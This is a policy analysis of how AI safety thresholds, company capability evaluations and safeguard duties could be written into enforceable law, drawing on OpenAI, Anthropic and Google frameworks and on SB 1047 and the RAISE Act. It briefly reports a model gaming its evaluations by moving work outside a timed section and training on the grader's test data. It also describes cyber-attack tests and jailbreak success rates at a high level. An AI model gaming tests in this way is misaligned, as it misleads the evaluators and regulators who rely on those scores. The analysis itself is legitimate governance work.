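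### Baselines that move with competitors

A threshold that measures uplift needs a baseline, which the drafter can fix or allow to move. OpenAI and Google use fixed baselines: the tools available in 2021 for OpenAI, and a world without generative AI for Google. With a moving baseline, a model is compared with whatever is "widely available" at the time, or is covered only if it would "uniquely" enable some harm. Under the "uniquely" test, if two companies offer models that enable the same harm, neither model meets the threshold.

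Suppose a law requires safeguards on any model that gives novices more help in making a weapon than widely available tools do. Company A releases such a model in March, with safeguards. In April a foreign developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model for anyone to download. When Company B releases its own equivalent in May, it has no duty to add safeguards, because its model gives novices no more help than they can already get. Company A can argue that its duty has ended too, even though the danger has grown.

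A company can also raise the baseline with its own models. If it releases a slightly better model every two months, each may give only minor uplift over the last, even though the tenth is far more dangerous than the first. Measuring each model against a fixed baseline avoids this problem because it captures the total increase.

Moving baselines are also hard to prove. The state would have to show what rival models could do on the day of release, which might require test results from companies that are not parties to the case.

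Google fixes the baseline for its thresholds, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, the "marginal risk" from its own release is probably low. Anthropic also allows itself to argue from marginal risk, but with conditions. If industry-wide risk is high and this argument helps to justify going ahead, Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

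One serious argument for measuring marginal risk is that restricting a model may inconvenience researchers and protect nobody if attackers can already download an equally capable one. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on leading models. Google likewise argues that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

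These arguments are stronger for a voluntary promise than for a law. A company's promise binds only that company, while a legislature can require the same safeguards of every developer in its jurisdiction. Anthropic accepts this and writes that outside governance of all the relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations. But a law still cannot bind developers outside its jurisdiction, which is a particular problem if they publish their models' weights, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

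A drafter could fix the baseline for the trigger and let a company cite its rivals' models when a regulator decides which safeguards the company needs. The company would then have to produce evidence about those models, and the duty would not disappear unnoticed.

### Turning company wording into numerical floors

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, attempts to replace the companies' differing phrases with shared numbers. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum, or "floor", for each danger and a common way to measure it. A company could still set a stricter threshold. The paper is based on slightly older versions of the three frameworks.

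One approach to misuse translates the companies' wording into expected harm. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage from each success. For example, it assumes that without AI there are 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords and take over accounts, with a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, for a total of $80 billion. It repeats the calculation with AI assistance, subtracts the original figure and adds up the differences across attack types. It then adjusts the total for how the company releases the model, since open weights allow more misuse than access limited to a few vetted customers.

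Anterola and colleagues base their cyber floor on a test called TLO, in which an AI agent tries to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. They propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards once its completion rate is distinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.5 completed none of 15 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 none of 10. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 and Mythos Preview 6 of 10. Both April models would have triggered the duty, regardless of which company built them.

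The rule has to specify the test conditions. Models do better when testers let them process more tokens, the small units of text that they read and write, and the improvement shows no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt with 100 million tokens might succeed with more, so the proposal fixes the budget at 100 million. It also requires testers to decide in advance what software to use around the model and how many attempts to allow. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of completing at least one attack in 10 attempts, but a 92% chance in 50.

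Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky run can't trigger the duty, but this fails with the method they chose, Clopper–Pearson. Under that method, the lower end is above zero after even one success. For one success in 10 attempts, it is about 0.3%. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1% would fix this. Two successes in 10 would pass, with a lower end of about 2.5%, and one would not.

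Outside testers could check the floor with standard cyber tests. Checking whether a company's safeguards reduce the danger enough would take much more evidence, including how often its identity checks accept impostors, how often users get around its monitoring, and how well it protects accounts and model weights. The paper says the floor can be verified now but not yet enforced, because no authority can demand this evidence from every company and punish those that miss the shared minimum.

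The dollar figures are much weaker than the test results. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, with public access, would add about $68 billion in cyber harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a company would have to cut dangerous exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. But the calculation starts from an estimate of $500 billion in annual global harm, and the true figure could plausibly be between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Many other inputs are their own assumptions, and they count no benefit from AI that helps defenders. They acknowledge these limits, and the floor does not depend on the dollar figures.

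One proposal for AI research sets a floor of five times the normal rate of progress for at least three months, measured by scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast, short of the required five. This calculation is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computers. It also measures progress made before the new model was available to help.

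The method produced no usable floor for biological weapons. The three companies' wording is already fairly similar at the lower level, but no existing test covers the whole process of making and using a weapon, still separates stronger models from weaker ones, and is widely accepted by experts. There are also almost no modern attacks from which to estimate success rates. Anterola and colleagues could only describe the evidence a future floor would need, particularly evidence of how much AI helps people obtain materials, prepare a weapon and deliver it. Better drafting could therefore remove some of the ambiguity in Tier 2 of OpenAI's framework, but there is not yet a test that can determine whether a model has reached that threshold.

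### Computing power and revenue

Legislators have mostly avoided these problems when deciding which companies a law covers. SB 53's framework duty depends on thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. A developer can calculate the first from its training records and read the second from its accounts. Two officials with the same documents should reach nearly the same answer. The company also knows in advance whether the law will apply, which helps with fair notice.

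Neither figure measures how dangerous a model is. Training compute excludes the computing power used to run a model, although the TLO results show that increasing this can make the same model a better attacker. A training-compute threshold can also miss specialised protein-design tools, which may need far less training than a general chatbot but could help someone design a biological agent. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, dangerous models will fall below the threshold. The threshold can also catch a very large model that has no dangerous abilities.

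Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a well-funded start-up can build a leading model before it sells anything, and a thief can do as much harm with a small company's model as with a large one's. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the law should cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with thresholds for both revenue and spending. The spending threshold would cover such start-ups, but the capability test brings back the problem of proof, because a company would have to test a model to find out whether the law's testing requirement applied.

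The two kinds of trigger work better in sequence. Compute and revenue can decide who must test and publish, since a mistake at that stage means either unnecessary paperwork for a company or an exemption for a small developer. A capability threshold can then decide who must add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI's legal framework already works roughly this way, because its tiers apply only to models that meet the definitions in California's and the EU's laws. A model trained with less compute could therefore fall outside the legal framework even if it had Tier 2 abilities, so the EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold is useful.

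## Company evaluations as proof that a threshold has been crossed

A capability threshold can trigger a duty to add safeguards only if somebody finds that a particular model has reached it. For now, the company that built the model usually makes that finding, keeps the evaluation results, and decides what they mean. A state trying to prove in court that a model crossed the threshold has to start from this evidence, much of which companies designed to show that a model is not yet dangerous.

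### From threat model to finding

In a typical company evaluation, OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, had reached High cyber capability, the level below Critical in its Preparedness Framework.

A company's evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use a model's abilities to cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that every severe cyber incident OpenAI studied had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. Google DeepMind had experts estimate what each stage of several past attacks had cost and how far AI could reduce that cost. With either method, a company is unlikely to test for a route to harm that it has overlooked.

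OpenAI then picked a proxy task for each skill, meaning a harmless substitute for a real attack. In one set of challenges, the model must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. In CVE-Bench, it must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. In Cyber Range, it must carry out a whole attack on an emulated network. OpenAI concedes that the break-in challenges follow scripted paths, that CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and that its emulated network lacks the defences and monitoring of a hardened target.

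Testers then tried to draw out the most the model can do, a step called elicitation. They gave GPT-5.3-Codex a Linux computer with hacking tools and ran it 16 times on each break-in challenge. On CVE-Bench, they measured how often a single attempt succeeded, to assess the model's consistency. They ran only 34 of the benchmark's 40 tasks because of technical problems.

OpenAI compared the scores with levels it had set in advance, and GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass all three tests. The previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI pairs with consistency, the two models scored 90% and 87%, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts (three at each of 34 tasks). OpenAI had other evidence too, but a slightly different pass level could change a model's legal status.

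Finally, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and its leaders review the scores "alongside other relevant evidence", which can include attacks by human experts and tests by outsiders. They then make the "holistic judgment" that OpenAI's legal framework describes.

| Step | Choice that can change the finding | Records a state would need |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which routes to harm to study | Scenarios the company considered and rejected |
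| Proxy task | Which tests stand in for the real ability | Reasons for choosing each test, and its known flaws |
| Elicitation | Tools, number of attempts, whether to remove refusal training | Settings and transcripts for every run, including abandoned ones |
| Score | The pass level, and how to count refusals | Raw results, and the date the company set the level |
| Expert review | Whom to ask, and in what words | Each expert's ratings and comments |
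| Decision | How to weigh conflicting evidence | Advice to the company's leaders, including dissent |

The company holds nearly all of these records. Outsiders mostly see the system card, a document the company publishes with a new model, and the company decides how detailed it is.

### What a test score can prove

Some of OpenAI's tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but OpenAI warns in its legal framework that passing them does not establish that it has. For example, OpenAI calls excellent results on all three cyber tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

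This asymmetry favours the company in court, because the state has to prove that the model crossed the threshold. If the state shows that the model passed every test, the company can cite its own published framework to argue that passing is not enough. The state would then need stronger evidence, such as an expert-led attack on well-defended software, and would need access to the model to get it.

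A low score also gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because it records what the model did with particular tools and a particular amount of effort. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound because better prompting, or better software around the model, may bring out more ability. When Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up a piece of code, the model achieved a 190-fold improvement with its standard software and a 427-fold improvement with an experimental version. Anthropic equated a 200-fold improvement with eight hours of work and a 300-fold improvement with forty, so the model was below the eight-hour mark or above the forty-hour mark depending on the software.

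A low score can rule out a threshold only if the testers tried about as hard as a capable attacker would, or left a margin for what they might have missed. Some companies leave such a margin. OpenAI, for example, counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that safety training does not hide an ability. This rule can matter a great deal, since GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time on one biology test.

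Scores can also overstate a model's capability if the model cheats. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview moved work outside the timed part of one task, and in another it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the invalid runs. A court could treat a score as a lower bound on capability only after someone had checked for cheating.

### Validity and reliability

Researchers who measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or a prisoner's risk of reoffending, ask whether a measure is valid and reliable. A valid measure reflects what it is supposed to measure, and a reliable one gives consistent results when different people apply it or the conditions change slightly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, applied both ideas to the first version of Anthropic's policy, treating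 its safety levels as a measurement of catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh argued that attacks by human testers have limited validity because their success depends on the testers' skill and imagination, which may not match those of real attackers.

In a biology test that Anthropic plans to retire, the model designs DNA fragments that should assemble into a dangerous virus and evade DNA suppliers' screening. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model acknowledges that the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not. Anthropic increasingly doubts that the results are a meaningful proxy for whether the designs are biologically viable.

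The same system card contains two examples of limited reliability. Chemistry experts rated how much help Mythos 5.1 gave with catastrophic scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic also updated the software for a multiple-choice virology test. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but a different model would have crossed a legal threshold of 0.57 under each version.

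Evaluators can improve reliability mostly by keeping test conditions constant and using more raters. Validity is harder for a legislature to secure, because naming a test in a statute does not make success on that test predict success in the real world.

### Staff surveys as evidence

Tests meant to rule out a capability stop being useful once models pass them all. This has already happened to the automated tasks that Anthropic used to check whether its models could take over AI research, so the company has had to rely more on what its staff think.

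To judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had crossed the threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with this evidence. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Anthropic followed up only with the five people who initially gave a more worrying answer, and one of them never directly answered the question. The survey also introduced its central table as a list of abilities "we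 don't expect to see".

METR also objected to the survey's validity. AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction, and a survey about replacement would miss this.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported such automation after months of public use. But in its summary of the original review, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog review of the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz also thought the release was correct but that Anthropic's process "is breaking down".

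Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview in April. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its software. Anthropic concluded that the results were consistent with the model not being such a replacement. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being one, and thought they did not. The two tests put the burden of proof on different sides. Weak evidence is consistent with almost anything, so the side that only has to show consistency will usually win.

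Anthropic's main stated reason was a "qualitative judgment" by its Responsible Scaling Officer, not the survey. The judgment was based on daily use of the model and conversations with staff, and Anthropic acknowledged that this basis was hard to make clear to outsiders. It also published examples of the model's failures, such as a tutorial in which a user kept finding factual errors after asking the model to check for them.

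One numerical indicator, Anthropic's capability index, was less reassuring. It had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling of progress caused by AI, and the company attributed the gain to other causes. This explanation may well be correct, but a prosecutor could not check it without internal records. By September 2026, when Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, it had redacted many of its indicators of acceleration from the public version of its risk report.

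### Acting before the proof is complete

A company can also treat a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule that out. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, whose launch later led to a dispute under SB 53, as High despite having no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level. Anthropic has likewise "conservatively" treated several models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, while saying that it is difficult to be fully confident whether they pass that threshold.

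The most consequential precautionary finding so far concerned Astra, the OpenAI model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI immediately tightened security, extended monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

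On 18 August OpenAI said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold, but by 1 September it had decided that Astra did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on these than the previous model, and found and used two unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

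The evidence is impressive, but the Critical threshold uses almost the same wording as cyber Tier 3, including its unclear terms. The published examples cover a browser, an operating system and a set of high-severity flaws. A company fighting a penalty could win by arguing that these are not "many" systems or "all" severity levels.

Precaution also used computing power and disrupted work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A significant number of research workloads were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI also warned customers that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems.

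### When the duty depends on the company's own decision

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. If a statute requires the company to follow that text, the safeguards become compulsory only when Anthropic makes that determination. Lawyers call this a subjective trigger because it depends on what the company concluded, whereas an objective trigger depends on facts that a court can find for itself.

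A court can still enforce a duty that is triggered by a company's own belief that its model has crossed the threshold. Skipping promised tests is a breach, and internal messages might show that the company's leaders held that belief while officially avoiding saying so. But a company is much harder to pursue if it tests half-heartedly, finds the results unclear and sincerely reaches no conclusion.

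Astra is good evidence that companies do not always exploit this gap, because OpenAI quickly made a finding that delayed its own product. Shakeel Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) objects that the public should not have to depend on companies acting this way. It describes a private company "grading its own homework" with no obligation to listen to outside testers. A company that is short of money or behind its rivals will also have a stronger incentive not to find that a threshold has been crossed.

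### Four drafting answers

The simplest objective trigger applies whenever a model has the listed ability, whether or not the developer knows it. Developers then gain nothing by staying ignorant, but one could be penalised for an ability that nobody knew how to elicit at the time, which raises the problem of fair notice. A milder version applies when the developer knows, or should know, that the model has the ability. The court then asks what a reasonable developer would have concluded. OpenAI already accepts a similar standard for a smaller duty. It updates its EU model reports if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds.

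The drawback of a "should know" standard is that it turns candid internal doubts into evidence. In a case about Mythos Preview, the state would first cite the four employees who gave a 50% chance. Anthropic could call experts to testify that such surveys are poorly calibrated, as METR also believes. Whoever won, other companies' lawyers might advise them to stop running surveys or to ask questions that produce legally safer answers.

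A law could presume that a model has crossed the threshold unless the company can rule it out. This follows the precautionary principle that Kasirzadeh recommends for the higher safety levels, under which the people proposing a risky activity must show that it is safe. It also suits the available tests, which companies designed to rule thresholds out. The company would have a reason to investigate further, since better evidence could free it from the duty.

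The main drawback of the presumption is false alarms. Suppose that 2 of 20 models have a dangerous ability, and that a test flags both of them along with a third of the other 18. Six of the eight flagged models are then false alarms. Once the test flags every new model, the presumption covers all of them and no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. A company that has already installed the safeguards may also lose interest in whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing that question when the relevant safeguards are in place, and it did not run its saturated research tests on Mythos 5.1. This saves effort, but it can leave nobody sure how far above the threshold a model is.

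The law could set a minimum testing effort by requiring qualified testers, enough computing power, a version of the model without refusal training, and a set number of attempts. METR's template framework has sections on qualified teams, adequate resources and rigorous evaluations that a drafter could adapt. The results from Claude Opus 4.6 suggest it would be useful to require the company to report the best score its staff obtained with any software, not only with the standard software. Such requirements have the usual drawbacks of precise rules, and they cost smaller developers relatively more.

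**A duty to keep records** would require the company to preserve its settings, transcripts, raw scores, survey answers and internal dissent for a fixed number of years. METR discovered the unanswered survey question only because Anthropic shared unpublished details. To discourage companies from discarding damaging records, a statute could let a court assume that missing records would have counted against the company. But some of these files would help a thief build a weapon or copy trade secrets, and employees may write fewer messages if they expect a prosecutor to read them. The records would make it possible to prove whether the company had met the other three duties, but would not reduce any danger by themselves.

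A drafter could combine the four in a hypothetical provision like this: "A developer shall apply the required safeguards when it knows or should know that a model has a listed capability. A model that reaches the screening score on the required test is presumed to have that capability unless the developer proves otherwise. The developer shall conduct the test as the agency prescribes and keep the complete results for five years."

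Under this clause, a state could establish the presumption with a single test result, and the company would have to produce the expensive evidence. The clause works only if someone other than the company chooses the test and the screening score, because the company could otherwise pick a test that its models reliably fail. The agency would also have to replace the test as models improve. Anthropic's research tasks, for example, would have needed replacing within months.

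## Defining adequate safeguards

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer owes the public some protection. To prove a breach, the state must also show that the protection was too weak, but company frameworks give a court little help in deciding how strong it had to be.

### Four phrases in OpenAI's legal framework

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risks exceed "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". It also promises to use "appropriate" mitigations and to apply "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept the residual risks.

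These phrases mostly define one another. OpenAI calls mitigations appropriate if they reduce risk to acceptable levels, but it does not say what level is acceptable. Its definition of severe harm specifies how large the harm must be, such as more than 50 deaths from a single incident, but gives no probability. Nothing in the text rules out a model with a one-in-ten chance of contributing to such an incident, or distinguishes it from a model with a one-in-a-million chance.

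| Phrase | Evidence that might show a breach | The company's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate" mitigations | Managers rejected a measure that their own experts recommended, and recorded no reason | The other measures suited this model and the way the company released it |
| "Acceptable levels" | An internal estimate of the risk was above a limit that the company had set for itself | The limit was a guide, and leaders weighed other evidence |
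| "Safety margins" | The company released a model that only just passed, with no allowance for error in the tests | The margin was a matter of expert judgment, not a number |
| "Sufficiently minimize" | Attackers succeeded about as often after the company added the measures as before | The risk fell, and the framework does not specify how far it had to fall |

OpenAI gives one example of a safety margin, its precautionary treatment of models that may have crossed a threshold. This treatment allows for error in measuring the model, but OpenAI gives no similar allowance for error in measuring the safeguards.

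The easiest promise to enforce is OpenAI's commitment to document why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. A state could prove that no such document existed. It might also show that one of the listed conditions had occurred, for example because testers had found a reliable way around a filter, but the framework does not then require OpenAI to withdraw the model.

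OpenAI is more specific about security, listing encryption of model weights in storage and in transit, multi-person approval for access, and limits on outgoing network connections where models run. An inspector could check each of these quickly, whereas a court would need expert testimony to decide whether protection against misuse is "appropriate".

### What twelve frameworks promise

Other companies' wording has similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published, as promised at Seoul. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.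 Companies could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on each criterion.

In a 2026 revision of the study, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, the Emirati company G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting commitments that others have already made.

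Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores for discretionary wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which most of the frameworks use for major steps like pausing development. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". This sentence adds no duty, because a company is already free to switch off its own product. Even if a state proved that the risks were material and unjustifiable, xAI could leave the system running without breaking its pledge.

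Several companies also left safeguards undefined until a model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic described its level 2 protections in detail but its level 3 protections mostly as results to achieve, such as "defense in depth". OpenAI described security measures for High models but not for Critical ones, and G42 described measures against misuse for its first three levels but not its fourth. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be sensible when nobody knows which measures will work, but it leaves a regulator unable to check whether a company is ready. A law could require each company to specify the safeguards for the next level before it trains a model that might reach that level. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, when it committed to writing its level 4 tests before training a level 3 model.

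Amazon, which named specific encryption standards, had the highest score for security measures, at 74%. The highest score for measures against misuse was 40%. Security teams can draw on decades of cybersecurity practice, but there is no equivalent body of practice for stopping a chatbot from helping someone poison people. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable limits on how often its misuse safeguards may fail. As an example of such a limit, Stelling and colleagues suggest requiring that fewer than 1% of "jailbreaks" (attempts to get around a model's refusals) succeed.

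A legal limit on attackers' success rate would have to specify how many attempts an attacker gets, how skilled the attacker is, and whether the company's monitoring would close the account before the attacker finishes. The number of attempts matters because if each has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The scores are a limited measure of safety because they cover what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a careful company with a terse framework would score badly. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third, and Anthropic has since replaced the version the researchers scored. But the wording matters more for enforcement than the ranking does, and anyone can check the findings about wording against the documents.

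### SB 1047's duty of reasonable care

A legislature can avoid these problems by imposing its own duty and listing what a court should consider. The California Legislature took this approach in the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have required developers to take reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm, which covered mass casualties and very costly damage. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such harm.

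The difference between these duties could have mattered in court. A developer can take every reasonable precaution and still have a model whose remaining risk is unreasonable. Read literally, the prohibition would have covered that developer too.

An earlier version of SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, changed this to "reasonable care" in August 2024. Calvin, writing for a group that supported the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. Courts were also already familiar with "reasonable care" from negligence cases.

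The final bill made four considerations "relevant but not conclusive" to whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework
- how faithfully it had followed that protocol
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks

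The comparison with other developers would have given a judge a starting point. The state could have shown a jury a rival's stricter commitment and asked why the defendant had not matched it. But if safeguards are weak across the industry, a developer can match its rivals and still have a weak protocol. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, even though few owners then supplied them. Because the bill's considerations were not conclusive, a California court could have reasoned similarly. However, none of the four considerations specified how much risk was "unreasonable".

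The shutdown requirement was much more concrete. Before training, a developer had to be able to promptly stop the training, the model, and every derivative it controlled. Its protocol had to describe when it would do so. A state could test the developer's ability to shut down with a drill. The requirement did not cover copies outside the developer's control, so it would have done little about a model whose weights were already public.

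Most violations would have led to fines only if they caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that would have been $10 million and then $30 million. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an order before any harm occurred.

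### The objections and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), written for a coalition of business groups, criticized "reasonable care" as vague. It asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not completely eliminate the chance of misuse. The bill did not require developers to eliminate that chance, because it prohibited only unreasonable risks. But a milder form of the question is fair, since a developer could not have known whether a jury would find a small remaining risk small enough. The Chamber also compared developers to engine makers who would be "automatically liable" for any dangerous car built around their engines. That was wrong about the final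 text, which based the duty on reasonable care.

*Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from the trade groups SIIA and CTA, makes a stronger objection. It argues that the bill assumed the existence of standards for measuring the risk of misuse, when there were none. This is largely right about numerical standards, as the missing limits on jailbreaks suggest. It is a weaker objection to a duty to take care, since a court can find a developer careless for ignoring a known flaw without measuring the total risk.

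In July, Anthropic (2024) objected to the state enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred. It had spent months drafting its own policy, and the first product launch under that policy still "uncovered many ambiguities". It wanted companies to choose the content of their protocols, and the state to police mainly whether companies published, followed and honestly described them. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to it.

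Anthropic's proposal would let a court judge a known event instead of a forecast. But the court would decide what counted as a good protocol only after people had died. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, which may be far less than the damage from a pandemic.

After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that auditors would have to decide whether a company had taken "reasonable care". It suggested that detailed rules might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years, the first two of which ended in August 2026.

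In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not mention "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk". The veto therefore provides little evidence about whether a better-targeted duty of care would be workable.

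### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

New York's legislature tried similar wording in June 2025. The first version of the RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted in the National Law Review. Developers also had to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. This second requirement contains two of the terms that are hardest to prove. The word "create" might also have let a company argue that its model added little risk because equally dangerous models were already on the market.

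By early December, negotiators had agreed to drop the ban and a requirement for detailed safety standards, according to a person familiar with the talks, cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Governor Hochul nevertheless signed a text that still contained the ban, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that it removed the ban. This was nine months before the Act's starting date, so no court had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

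In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address" the risks. This fairly describes the state laws, though the EU's AI Act does require developers, in broad terms, to reduce risks. ARI wants the government to set the standard, because someone would still have to decide what "adequately" means.

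### How older safety laws gave open terms content

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to find that a nuclear plant will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress did not define the phrase. The NRC sets detailed rules and presumes that a plant that follows them provides adequate protection.

A nuclear plant's owner must show by calculation that if the reactor loses its cooling water, the metal around the fuel will stay at or below 2,200°F. One approved method requires the owner to assume that the fuel gives off 20% more leftover heat than the standard estimate. An inspector can check this safety margin, unlike OpenAI's.

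The NRC can also require more than its existing rules do. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and justified the order as necessary for adequate protection. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it for improvements beyond that level. In 1989 the same court allowed the NRC to keep judging adequacy case by case, without a general definition.

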